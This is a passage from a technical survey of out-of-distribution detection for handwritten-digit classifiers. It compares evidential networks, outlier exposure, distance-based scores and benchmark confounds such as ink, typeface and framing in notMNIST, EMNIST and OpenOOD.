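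They illustrate the problem with a coin. Suppose it lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, and a model must give a distribution over the coin's true probability of heads. If an ordinary loss, such as squared error, is averaged over that distribution, the loss is lowest when the whole distribution is at 0.7. A model that minimises this loss is therefore completely certain after 10 tosses, just as it would be after 10,000.

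A penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution prevents this collapse, but the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, controls the uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and measured the entropy of the best distribution, where 0 means complete certainty and 9.97 means a uniform distribution.

| Penalty weight | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
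| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

More tosses reduced the uncertainty, as they should, except with the smallest weight. But the result after 1,000 tosses with a weight of 0.1 was the same as after 100,000 tosses with a weight of 10. A user therefore can't tell from the uncertainty how much data the model had without also knowing the weight.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the proofs by Bengs and colleagues but reached a similar conclusion by another route. They showed that several evidential losses make the network match a fixed target. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best alphas for an image $x$ are

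$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p(k \mid x)}{\lambda}$$

where $p(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of digit $k$. For a clear 7, this probability is 1. A weight of 0.1 gives $\alpha_7 = 11$, $S = 20$ and an uncertainty of 0.5, while a weight of 0.01 gives an uncertainty of 0.09. The number of training digits does not appear in the formula. When Shen and colleagues trained networks on growing amounts of real data, accuracy improved but the measured uncertainty about the model stayed almost constant.

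This formula doesn't apply exactly to the original evidential network. Its squared-error loss has no equally simple solution, and its penalty excludes evidence for the correct digit. More evidence for the correct digit therefore always reduces the loss, so uncertainty about a clear 7 can keep falling with longer training, even without new data, much as the coin model collapses into certainty.

These arguments mostly concern familiar images. They don't imply that evidential networks fail to detect letters, because a network can still produce less total evidence for letters than for digits. Shen and colleagues regard evidential networks as OOD detectors similar to *energy-based* ones, which score an image by

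$$\ln \sum_{k=0}^{9} e^{z_k}$$

Unlike softmax, this score rises when every logit increases by the same amount. Many evidential networks use $e^{z_k}$ as $\alpha_k$, so their $S$ is the same sum before the logarithm is taken. In tests with CIFAR-10 photographs, a smaller penalty weight always improved detection. This fits the idea that the network is simply learning to produce a large total for familiar images.

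Supporters can reply that a detector can be useful without measuring ignorance exactly. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to data on users' clicks, acknowledges that its training doesn't produce the right distribution in theory. It cites advice to treat evidential learning as a heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty, and uses early stopping and a reward for spread-out distributions to keep the model from becoming too certain. That defence is reasonable for ranking letters below digits, but it doesn't justify reading an uncertainty of 0.1 as a definite amount of missing knowledge.

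Shen and colleagues propose a more thorough repair, in which they train several networks on different random subsets of the data and then train one network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The approach draws on *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), which proposes an ideal distribution for comparison and argues that evidential networks don't match it. The repaired method was among the best in detection tests on photographs. It needs only one network after training, but the developer must still train the others first.

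*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) develops evidential networks further. Manchingal proposes an alternative in *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a network that can assign belief to a group of classes, such as "4 or 9", without dividing it among the classes in the group. Ten digits form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the method keeps only some of them. Manchingal reports better OOD detection than with traditional approaches, and the tests on MNIST networks include images of clothing and Japanese characters.

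### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

A more direct way to make a network unsure about letters is to include unfamiliar images in its training. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) notes that evidential methods can struggle to produce sensible uncertainty, and lists training on OOD examples among the proposed solutions. The papers it cites for this include a later one by Sensoy and other colleagues.

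Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained a version of LeNet on MNIST digits and handwritten Latin letters. For digits, they kept the usual cross-entropy loss. For letters, they used

$$-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \ln p_k$$

This *Entropic Open-Set loss* is lowest, at 2.30, when every digit has a probability of 0.1. If the network gives one digit 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, the loss is 4.15. Training therefore pushes the ten logits for a letter towards equality.

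A second loss, Objectosphere, also changes the length of the feature vector, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared features. It penalises short vectors for digits and long ones for letters. The network's last layer has no added constants, so a vector of zeros produces ten equal logits. Ordinary networks already tend to produce shorter vectors for unfamiliar images, and the loss strengthens this tendency. Without any training on letters, the average length was 95 for digits and 32 for unfamiliar images. With Objectosphere, the averages were 77 and 2.

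Dhamija and colleagues tested the networks on 18,724 notMNIST images. They set the threshold to accept a chosen share of the letters, then counted the digits that the network both accepted and classified correctly. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring them doesn't change it. They had found that squaring an ensemble's confidences made the ensemble look better on the curve of accuracy against threshold used in the 2016 ensemble experiment.

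| Training | Digits read correctly, 0.1% of letters accepted | 1% accepted | 10% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 34.0% | 49.5% | 82.9% |
| Letters as an eleventh class | 71.8% | 90.7% | 96.2% |
| Entropic Open-Set loss | 85.8% | 95.2% | 97.8% |
| Objectosphere loss | 89.7% | 95.6% | 97.7% |

When the threshold let through about 187 letters, the ordinary network rejected roughly half the digits, but the networks trained with the new losses rejected only a few percent. The new losses also did better than adding an eleventh class for unfamiliar images, especially at strict thresholds. Dhamija and colleagues suggest this is because an eleventh class forces all such images into one region of the feature space, even if some of them resemble particular digits. The difference between the two new losses is less certain, because the simpler one did as well or better from some random starting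 weights.

They also report clearly better results than the 2016 ensemble on notMNIST. But that ensemble had trained only on digits and altered copies of them, so the comparison doesn't show that one network is generally better than several.

### Why training on letters makes the question easier

The training letters were handwritten and the test letters were printed, but both sets contain the letters A to J. During training, the network can learn to tell a D from a 0 by its straight left side, which most printed Ds also have. A good result on notMNIST therefore shows that the network can reject printed versions of letters it learned to reject in handwritten form, which is useful but different from rejecting letters that were absent from its training data.

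Keeping training images out of the test doesn't remove this advantage. *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an MNIST network adjusted with 50,000 EMNIST letters and tested only on other images. If those were also handwritten letters, they would still share the training letters' shapes, pen strokes and preparation. Training on A to M and testing on N to Z would separate the shapes but leave the other similarities.

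A network trained only on digits has not been taught to distinguish them from other characters. Training it on some letters as well teaches part of that distinction, and testing it on different letters measures how well what it learned generalises. This is an easier test than one where the network has trained only on digits, because its designers have already guessed correctly what kind of unfamiliar image will arrive. Dhamija and colleagues call the kinds used in training "known unknowns" and all others "unknown unknowns". The earlier warning about tuning a detector on the test letters applies even more strongly here, because training can adjust every weight in the network.

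Their other results show how much the guess matters. Training on letters taught the digit network to reject photographs, but training on CIFAR photographs did not teach it to reject handwritten letters. Photographs differ so much from digits that the network can reject them without learning the finer differences between a digit and a letter. Hein and colleagues had a similar result when they trained on noise images, which greatly reduced the network's confidence on photographs but barely changed it on handwritten letters.

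Similar training images don't guarantee success on every new kind of input either. In another experiment, Dhamija and colleagues trained a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs to reject photographs of other objects, then tested it on house numbers. When the networks accepted 1% of the house numbers, the Entropic Open-Set network classified 42.8% of the familiar photographs correctly, compared with 46.0% for an ordinary network. The best version of Objectosphere reached 54.5%.

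Their tests of the digit network on Devanagari, a script used for Nepali and other languages, come closer to testing unfamiliar input, because the letters used in training were all Latin. When 1% of the Devanagari characters were accepted as digits, the ordinary network read 7.8% of real digits correctly, compared with 96.6% for the network trained with Objectosphere. The benefit can therefore extend to an alphabet not used in training, although both alphabets were handwritten.

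Training on letters still makes sense if the developer expects letters in use. A mail-sorting machine will receive them, and leaving them out of training would make it perform worse. The developer then needs a different probe set to estimate how the machine responds to unexpected input, such as a drawing or a stamp.

### Broader and artificial outliers

One way to depend less on a lucky guess is to train on a very varied collection. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, start with a trained classifier and continue its training with a combined loss:

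$$-\ln p_y(x) \; - \; \frac{\lambda}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \ln p_k(x')$$

Here $x$ is a familiar image with the correct class $y$, and $x'$ is an unfamiliar training image, or outlier. The second term is the Entropic Open-Set loss, weighted by $\lambda$, which they set to 0.5 for images. They keep the outliers separate from the test data and do not adjust the method for each test set.

They applied this to a classifier of digits in photographs of house numbers, using small photographs from the web as outliers. Average AUROC across the probe sets rose from 98.0% to almost 100%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, the share of familiar digits wrongly rejected fell from 6.3% to 0.1%. The classifier could detect letters in street photographs, although its outliers were photographs of natural scenes and objects.

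This seems to conflict with the MNIST result, where using CIFAR photographs as outliers failed to make the network recognise letters as unfamiliar. The two settings differ in several ways, and no experiment isolates the cause. Letters in street photographs have colours and backgrounds that photographic outliers can help a network recognise, while handwritten letters look almost the same as MNIST digits. The web collection is also far larger than CIFAR and may include some lettering. Variety seems to matter too. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy versions of images as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other images.

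*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) describes a *prior network*, which produces a Dirichlet distribution, like an evidential network, but is trained with a target distribution for both familiar and unfamiliar images. The alphas should add up to 1,000 for a digit, with almost all of the total on the correct class, and each should be 1 for an outlier. For MNIST, Malinin and Gales generated the outliers instead of collecting them. They fitted a simple statistical model to the digits and increased its variability so that it produced images at the edge of the training data.

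The researchers tested the prior network on Omniglot's handwritten characters, after training it on no real characters other than digits. Its confidence separated digits from Omniglot characters with an AUROC of 100.0%, compared with 98.7% for an ordinary network and 99.2% for dropout. The ordinary network's score left little room for improvement, but the difference was larger when the researchers added strong noise to every training and test image, which made many digits ambiguous. The AUROC of the ordinary network's entropy fell from 98.8% to 58.4%, while a score based on the spread of the prior network's Dirichlet distribution still reached 99.8%.

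Malinin and Gales also tested the network on SEMEION, a set of 1,593 handwritten digits that differ from MNIST digits mainly in having no empty border. The prior network separated the two sets with an AUROC of 99.5%, compared with 92.7% for an ordinary network. They counted this as better detection, but every SEMEION image has a correct label among the ten digits. A system that used this score to reject unfamiliar images would send many readable digits to a person for review because they fill the frame.

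More outlier data doesn't always improve detection. Yang and colleagues compared over 30 methods in OpenOOD and concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary or needed further study. They also concluded that methods applied to an already trained network were generally no worse than those that required special training.

### Distance from the training digits

Distance-based methods detect unfamiliar input without outliers or a new loss. They use the vector $f(x)$ that a trained network's last hidden layer produces for each image. Images of the same digit tend to have similar vectors. If a letter's vector is far from those of all the training digits, the detector can reject the letter even when softmax gives high confidence.

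The Mahalanobis method first calculates the average feature vector $\mu_k$ for each digit. It also calculates a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary around these averages and how they vary together. The distance from an image to digit $k$ is then

$$d_k(x) = \sqrt{(f(x) - \mu_k)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x) - \mu_k)}$$

The smallest of the ten distances is the score, and a high score means the image is unfamiliar. The matrix matters because some differences are more unusual than others. Suppose a network has two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within each digit class. An image that differs only in the first feature, by 2, from the average for the digit 7 has a distance of 1, which is normal. The same difference in the second feature gives a distance of 4, which is rare.

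A single average can misrepresent a digit that people write in different ways. If 7s with a crossbar have a feature value near 3 and those without one have a value near −3, their average is about 0. A letter with a value of 0 would be close to the average 7, even though no 7 lies near it. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by storing the features of the training digits and measuring the letter's distance to, say, the fifth closest, which would be about 3 here. The method has to store up to 60,000 vectors, while the Mahalanobis method needs only ten averages and one matrix.

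The best direct evidence on letters so far comes from Raina and Schmah, who found that a nearest-neighbour distance between logits detected notMNIST letters better than softmax entropy did. Distances between hidden features might work better still, because logits contain less information than the features they come from, but Raina and Schmah did not test them.

### When letters land on digit features

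Distance-based scores help only if the network gives letters and digits different features. If it maps a particular D to the same vector as a typical 0, the D gets the same Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores as that 0 and passes for a familiar digit. More training digits won't necessarily help, because telling digits apart may never require the detail that distinguishes a D from a 0.

Dhamija and colleagues showed such overlap by plotting each image as a point, using a version of LeNet with only two features in its last hidden layer. When they trained the network on digits alone, many Devanagari characters fell among the digits, and most received high confidence. Adding Latin letters as an eleventh class moved most of the Devanagari characters into that class's region, but many still overlapped with digits. The overlap is probably smaller in an ordinary network, because two features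 leave much less room to separate characters than the 500 in the LeNet used by Sensoy and colleagues.

A detector could use earlier layers, where the network has discarded less detail. GRAM, one of the methods Yang and colleagues include, calculates statistics inside the hidden layers. But earlier features retain more information about stroke width and texture, which could make a detector reject a printed 7 along with the letters.

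Some evidential networks use features in a similar way. *Posterior Network* (2020) estimates the density of each class's training examples at an image's features. As Shen and colleagues describe it, the evidence for a digit is this density multiplied by the number of training examples of that digit. With 6,000 training 7s and a density of 0.01, the evidence for a 7 is 60. If the density for the other digits is zero, the probability of a 7 is 0.87 and the uncertainty is 0.14. When an image's features are far from those of all the digits, the evidence approaches zero and the uncertainty approaches 1.

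This solves a problem with the original evidential network, whose evidence can take any value on images unlike its training data. It doesn't help with a D that has the features of a 0, because the density is high for those features. Density is also hard to estimate when there are many features. In their tests on photographs, Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage over simpler evidential methods.

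### Choosing an assumption

A developer who trains a network on outliers has to make assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs will look like. These may be narrow, as with handwritten letters, or broad, as with millions of web photographs, but the training gives no guarantee for inputs outside them. A developer who measures distance from the training digits doesn't need to predict what unfamiliar inputs will look like, but has to assume that the network's features will separate them from digits. Evidential networks trained only on digits rely on the same assumption, because they calculate evidence from features.

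Training on outliers is the better choice when the likely unfamiliar inputs are known and easy to collect, such as alphabet letters on mail. A distance-based method is more attractive when nobody can predict them, but it assumes that the network's features separate digits from everything else, which is harder to check. A developer can test this on letters, photographs or any other images at hand, but a network that passes may still give some untested kind of image the same features as a 0.

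## How much of a good score comes from appearance alone?

A detector could score well on notMNIST by responding to appearance alone, regardless of whether the images show letters or digits. The letters are printed, with heavier strokes and a different layout, and any of these differences could be enough to separate them from MNIST digits. No published experiment seems to separate the effect of appearance on a notMNIST score from the effect of class. Indirect evidence suggests that the effect of appearance depends on the detector. It may explain much of the success of methods that rebuild the image or measure distance from the training digits, but it may make letters harder to detect using softmax confidence.

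### Ink, edges and empty space

Average brightness is the simplest measure of appearance. The pixels of the MNIST training images have a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081 on a scale from 0 (background) to 1 (full ink), according to code and output in a forum post titled *MNIST mean and std*. An average digit therefore has as much ink as about 102 fully bright pixels out of 784.

The notMNIST letters are much brighter than the MNIST digits. People who train on the letters often subtract half the maximum brightness from every pixel, which leaves an average fairly close to zero, so the original average must be fairly close to half the maximum. If the average is 0.4 to 0.5 of the maximum, a typical letter has the same total brightness as 314 to 392 fully bright pixels, or three to four times that of a digit.

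There seems to be no published AUROC for brightness alone on these two sets, but a rough calculation shows what it might be. Suppose the brightness of whole images follows a bell curve in each set, with a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.04 for digits, and a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.15 for letters. The means are realistic, but the standard deviations are invented. If a detector treats darker images as more familiar, its AUROC is

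$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.45 - 0.13}{\sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.15^2}}\right) = \Phi(2.06) \approx 98\%$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. This detector would beat the 85% that softmax confidence achieved in 2016, and it doesn't even need a neural network. Anyone who has both sets can replace the invented numbers with real ones in a few minutes. The result would be a useful baseline, because a complicated method that only matches it may be measuring little more than ink.

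Letters are also laid out differently from digits. An MNIST digit fits in a box of 400 pixels. A letter with as much ink as 314 to 392 fully inked pixels would almost fill that box, so many letters must extend beyond it. A detector could catch these letters by checking for ink near the edge of the image.

Some differences are hard for a person to notice. The original MNIST scans were purely black and white, and the grey pixels come from the smoothing used to shrink them, as LeCun explains in *MNIST handwritten digit database*. Software that draws letters from font files may produce different grey edges, and a network can use that difference even if it has nothing to do with which character is shown.

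But an unusual appearance doesn't always make an image easier to detect. More ink can strengthen the signals inside a network and so widen the gaps between its logits. Brightening random noise raised the softmax confidence of Hein and colleagues' MNIST network to nearly 100%. If heavy type has a similar effect, it raises softmax confidence on letters and lowers the AUROC.

### A perfect score from damaged digits

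Hendrycks and Gimpel built an add-on detector that reached an AUROC of 100% on notMNIST without training on any letters. They attached a decoder to an MNIST classifier, which is a second set of layers for rebuilding the original image from the classifier's features. They trained both parts together on ordinary digits and then froze them.

Next, they added a few layers, which they called an abnormality module, and trained them to tell ordinary training digits from digits they had blurred, rotated or added random noise to. The module's inputs include the squared difference between each pixel of the image and the same pixel in the rebuilt version. The table compares the module's AUROC with that of the same classifier's softmax confidence.

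| Probe set | Softmax confidence | Add-on detector |
|---|---|---|
| notMNIST letters | 87% | 100% |
| Omniglot characters | 95% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in greyscale | 98% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 88% | 100% |
| Uniform noise | 99% | 100% |

The percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so 100% means at least 99.5%. The result shows that the classifier's features and the rebuilt image contain enough information to separate the two sets almost perfectly, and that softmax confidence misses some of it. The module trained only on digits, so the result can't come from tuning on the test letters.

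The result doesn't show what the module responds to. The module learned to classify a blurred 7 as abnormal even though it is still a 7, so training reinforced responses to appearance even when the class had not changed. It might well reject a clean 7 in a bold typeface, but Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test it on printed digits.

Errors in the rebuilt image could in principle reveal a new class, but thick strokes also cause them. If the decoder turns a D into something like a 0, the straight left side leaves an error. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a bold printed 7 covers 300 pixels and the decoder rebuilds it as a handwritten 7 that covers 100. About 200 pixels are then wrong, while the straight side of a thin handwritten D might account for only 20, so the printed 7 would look more abnormal than the D.

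A speech experiment in the same paper shows that such a module can detect changes that hardly affect the classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained the module on speech mixed with artificial noise, then tested it on speech with realistic background sounds. The classifier's error rate was 29.69% on clean speech and 30.43% on distorted speech. For restaurant noise, AUROC was 68% with softmax confidence and 95% with the module. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that knowing an input is unusual can be useful even if the classifier still labels it correctly. However, a system that sent all such recordings to a person would send many that the classifier could have labelled correctly.

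The score on Omniglot is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the module only separates print from handwriting, because Omniglot is handwritten too. But its characters come from a different collection than MNIST's digits, and the researchers resized images where necessary, so the module could still have told the two apart by stroke width or framing.

### Four sets of characters

A researcher can separate style from class by testing the same network on all four combinations.

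| | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | MNIST | EMNIST |
| Typeset | Typography-MNIST | notMNIST |

The usual test doesn't include typeset digits. *Typography-MNIST (TMNIST)* (Magre and Brown, 2022) provides 29,900 of them, one of each digit in each of 2,990 font styles.

The researcher sets the threshold so that the detector rejects 5% of the MNIST test digits, then applies the same threshold to the other three sets. The rejection rates below are invented to show the patterns that different detectors would produce.

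| Detector | Handwritten digits | Typeset digits | Handwritten letters | Typeset letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to style | 5% | 90% | 8% | 91% |
| Responds to class | 5% | 7% | 88% | 90% |
| Responds partly to each | 5% | 50% | 45% | 92% |
| Rejects anything unusual | 5% | 90% | 88% | 98% |

The usual test covers only the first and last columns, and all four detectors score well on it. The style detector scores slightly higher than the class detector, although it accepts 92% of handwritten letters as digits and rejects nine out of ten printed digits.

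It is tempting to reduce the four rates to two averages. The effect of class is the average increase in rejections from digits to letters:

$$\frac{(\text{handwritten letters} - \text{handwritten digits}) + (\text{typeset letters} - \text{typeset digits})}{2}$$

The style effect is the corresponding average for the change from handwriting to type. The style detector has a class effect of 2 points and a style effect of 84, while the class detector has a class effect of 83 and a style effect of 2. The last two detectors have similar averages, with class and style effects of 41 and 46 points for one and 45.5 and 47.5 for the other. But they behave very differently on typeset digits and handwritten letters, so the results should include all four rates.

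A network trained on handwriting may misclassify some typeset digits, and low confidence on those digits is appropriate. The researcher should count as mistakes only the rejected typeset digits that the network would have classified correctly.

Characters also need to be framed the same way in all four sets, but in the downloaded versions they aren't. Magre and Brown shrink and centre each character as in MNIST, while Cohen and colleagues make each EMNIST character fill as much of the image as possible. A detector that rejects EMNIST letters may therefore be reacting to their size.

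A difference in the empty border around the characters can produce a high score even without letters or printed type. Malinin and Gales's prior network separated MNIST almost perfectly from SEMEION, whose handwritten digits, unlike MNIST's, have no such border.

The simplest solution is to process all four sets in the same way. For the typeset half, Magre and Brown's letters are a better choice than notMNIST. Their alphabet file contains 94 keyboard characters, including digits and letters, in the same font styles and framing. A researcher can compare a 7 and an A from the same font, so that stroke weight hardly differs. For the handwritten half, EMNIST includes digits that have gone through the same conversion as its letters. Both also come from the same collection of handwriting forms, so a network trained on the digits and tested on the letters would encounter few differences besides class.

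No published study appears to fill all four cells for a single network.

### What happens with handwritten letters

The best available evidence on handwritten letters comes from Hein and colleagues. Besides ordinary training and training with noise images, they tried a method called ACET. ACET alters each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, then trains the network to have low confidence on the altered image.

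| Training | AUROC, handwritten letters | Letters accepted | AUROC, clothing | Clothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.3% | 37.4% | 97.2% | 12.1% |
| With noise images | 89.5% | 35.8% | 99.4% | 2.7% |
| ACET | 91.2% | 31.3% | 99.8% | 0.3% |

The threshold in each row accepts 95% of MNIST digits. ACET almost eliminated the clothing images that passed as digits but reduced the number of accepted letters by only about a sixth.

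Training on distorted or meaningless images therefore helped most when the test images looked very different from digits. The add-on detector was also trained on artificially abnormal images, and its score on printed letters rose from 87% to 100%. It should do nearly as well on EMNIST if it recognises unknown characters, but worse if it relies on heavy strokes and framing. Hein and colleagues did not test notMNIST, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper appeared before EMNIST, so neither paper makes this comparison.

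With plain softmax confidence, printed letters don't seem easier to detect than handwritten ones. Ordinary networks had AUROCs of 88% to 90% on EMNIST in experiments by Hein and colleagues and by Rashid and colleagues. On notMNIST, Hendrycks and Gimpel's networks and Raina and Schmah's LeNet, when trained on its largest training set, had AUROCs of 82.5% to 87%. This is weak evidence because the networks and amounts of training data differ, but it fits the idea that extra ink makes a softmax classifier more confident.

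The size and position of the characters may also account for part of the EMNIST scores. Cohen and colleagues trained identical networks on MNIST and on digits from their own conversion, and accuracy was higher on the new digits for every size of network. They think this is probably because the new digits are larger, which leaves fewer blank pixels and preserves more information. Hein and colleagues trained with random crops, which probably made their network less sensitive to a character's position, but they don't report resizing the letters to match MNIST.

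### Letters that look like digits

Some letters are hard to detect because they look the same as digits. The clearest case is the letter I, on which the ensemble of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues agreed most. It disagreed more about letters that didn't look like MNIST digits. The usual test still counts every confident answer on an I as an error.

Whether it is an error depends on how often such letters occur. Suppose half of all 1s and half of all Is are indistinguishable vertical strokes, and that the ten digits are equally common, as are the letters A to J. Among 9,900 digits and 100 letters, 495 of these strokes are 1s and five are Is, so a classifier that labels every such stroke a 1 with a confidence of 0.99 is perfectly calibrated on them. Among 5,000 digits and 5,000 letters, there are 250 of each, and the right confidence is 0.5. The image is the same in both cases, so a network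 cannot determine the right confidence from the pixels alone.

A person reading an address would use the surrounding characters to tell a letter from a similar digit. Neither MNIST nor notMNIST provides any, and EMNIST also enlarges every character, which removes the relative size of letters as a clue. Cohen and colleagues found that a lower-case l, a lower-case i and a 1 accounted for a significant share of the mistakes even when the classifier had trained on all three. A detector that has never trained on letters is unlikely to do better.

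Removing the look-alikes raises the score by an amount that is easy to bound. The AUROC for a set of letters is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their size. If a group makes up a share $w$ of the letters and has an AUROC of $a$, and the whole set has an AUROC of $A$, then the remaining letters have an AUROC of

$$\frac{A - wa}{1 - w}$$

The letter I can't account for the whole gap between the 2016 score of 85% on notMNIST and a perfect score. Images of I make up about a tenth of the letters. If the network ranked them no better than chance, removing them would raise the AUROC to 88.9%. In the worst case, where the network gave every I more confidence than every digit, removing them would raise it to 94.4%.

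Look-alikes could matter more for EMNIST. If o, i and l were the only problem letters and each made up 1/26 of the set, removing them would raise Hein and colleagues' AUROC from 88.3% to 93.3% if the AUROC on those three letters was 50%, and to 99.8% in the worst case, where it was 0%. Look-alikes explain less of the threshold result. The network accepted 37.4% of the letters, but these three make up only 11.5% of the set, so even if it accepted all of them, it must also have accepted 29% of the rest.

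Removing individual images is better than removing whole letters. An I with broad serifs doesn't look much like a handwritten 1, while a carelessly written B can look exactly like an 8. EMNIST's letter set also puts capital and lowercase letters in the same class, so removing l would remove every L.

The choice of which letters to exclude must not depend on the network's confidence, because a researcher could otherwise reach any score by discarding the letters that the network got wrong. People who don't know the network's answers could look at each image and say which digit, if any, it might be. The researcher would then report the score with and without the images that most people read as digits. High confidence would be understandable on those images but much harder to defend on the rest.

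### Is notMNIST "near" MNIST?

Researchers often sort probe sets into "near" and "far". In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues define near sets as those that only introduce new classes (semantic shift), and far sets as those that also look obviously different. They list notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST as near MNIST because these sets "share a similar background style", and list photographs and textures as far.

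MNIST, notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST all have plain backgrounds, as the description says, and notMNIST is certainly closer to MNIST than a photograph is. But notMNIST differs from MNIST in more than its classes. Its characters are printed, have several times as much ink and fill more of the frame. Fashion-MNIST fits the description even less well, since a picture of a coat has no pen strokes.

The "near" label matters because near sets are meant to answer the criticism that early benchmarks let methods succeed by detecting superficial differences between datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and reply that recent work concentrates on near sets. However, the near group for MNIST still contains superficial differences.

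OpenOOD also has a test in which appearance hardly changes. It trains a classifier on six of the ten MNIST digits, uses the other four as the unfamiliar images, and averages the results over five different splits. The handwriting, scanning and framing are the same for both sets of digits. The table compares AUROC on these held-out digits with the average for the near group.

| Method | Held-out digits | notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST |
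|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 96.2% | 91.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| ViM (logits combined with unusual features) | 88.8% | 94.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| GRAM (statistics from hidden layers) | 82.3% | 73.9% |

Mahalanobis distance beats softmax confidence by 6.5 points on the near group but trails it by 6.4 points on held-out digits. This would be expected if the distance responds strongly to appearance and the near group looks very different from the training images. ViM shows a similar pattern. But the nearest-neighbour method does well in both tests, so a distance-based method need not be this sensitive to appearance. GRAM does worse on the near group, although it is the best of the five on the far sets, with 99.8%.

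The comparison has several weaknesses. The two columns come from different classifiers, one trained on six digits and the other on ten. Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, and the near average mixes letters with clothing. Still, the results are a good reason not to choose a detector by its notMNIST score alone, because the ranking can reverse when only the class changes.

### When unfamiliar inputs look familiar

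Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, propose a third category, "adjacent", for unfamiliar inputs that share nearly all their features with the training data. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of happy and angry faces might receive the same faces with a frightened expression, so that only the expression distinguishes the new class.

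Their main target is detectors that learn without class labels. Such a detector trains on a substitute task, such as filling in missing parts of an image. Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where the substitute task depends only on $x_1$ and the class $y$ depends only on $x_2$. They prove that the most compressed features $z$ that still solve the task contain no information about the class:

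$$I(y; z) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The detector then cannot detect a new class. Choosing different training classes doesn't help, because the choice provides no information about $x_1$.

In real images the two parts are rarely independent, so Yang, Yu and Desell also ran experiments on photographs of facial expressions, cars and food. For each set, they trained on a random 75% of the classes and used the remaining 25% as unfamiliar input. They repeated this three times with different classes.

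| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, trained with labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| Distance in features learned by matching altered copies of an image | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Error in filling in hidden parts of an image | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |

The methods without labels had AUROCs close to chance in most cases, although similar methods do well on ordinary benchmarks. Yang, Yu and Desell explain that when the unfamiliar images come from another dataset, a detector can separate them by features unrelated to the class. In an extreme case, a detector that measured only brightness could do very well on notMNIST and still fail to flag a digit that was missing from its training data.

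The add-on detector resembles these methods in that its task, telling a clean digit from a blurred one, doesn't require knowing which digit it is. The theorem doesn't apply to it directly, because it uses features from a classifier trained with labels, and those features may contain the information needed to recognise a new character. Its perfect score on notMNIST doesn't show whether it uses that information.

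Researchers who study open set recognition have long held out some classes of a dataset, and OpenOOD's test with six digits does the same, so the basic procedure is older than the test Yang, Yu and Desell describe as new to OOD detection. The 2025 study adds classes that differ only in small details, and a proof of why some detectors must miss them. Ordinary softmax confidence did best of the three methods in the table, but its AUROC was about 70% on faces and cars, far below its 96.2% on held-out MNIST digits. Two digits usually differ in their whole shape, while two car models may differ only in a headlight, so even a test that keeps handwriting and framing constant can be easy.

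## Do results on digits and letters carry over to other data?

Results on digits and letters carry over fairly well to some small photographs, but they are a poor guide to larger and more varied ones. In a 2022 comparison of over 30 detection methods, the method that performed best with MNIST as the training set barely beat chance on a set of photographs. The benchmark behind that comparison has since stopped using MNIST as a training set in its main tests and now uses it as an easy set of outliers.

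### The same methods on four training sets

For the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues tested detection methods on classifiers of digits and of photographs. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection in 1,000 classes. For each training set, the table gives AUROC on the near group, the unfamiliar images that they considered most similar to the training data.

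| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 91.5% | 86.9% | 80.1% | 69.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 66.5% | 51.4% | 68.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.5% | 90.5% | 79.9% | 80.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 96.1% | 90.6% | 82.7% | not tested |

The near group for MNIST contains notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, although both differ from MNIST in more than their classes. The MNIST column averages the AUROC for the two datasets, but the average still sets a lower limit for notMNIST. Mahalanobis distance averaged 98.0%, so it scored at least 96.0% on notMNIST, since AUROC cannot exceed 100%. For softmax confidence, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of only 83.0%.

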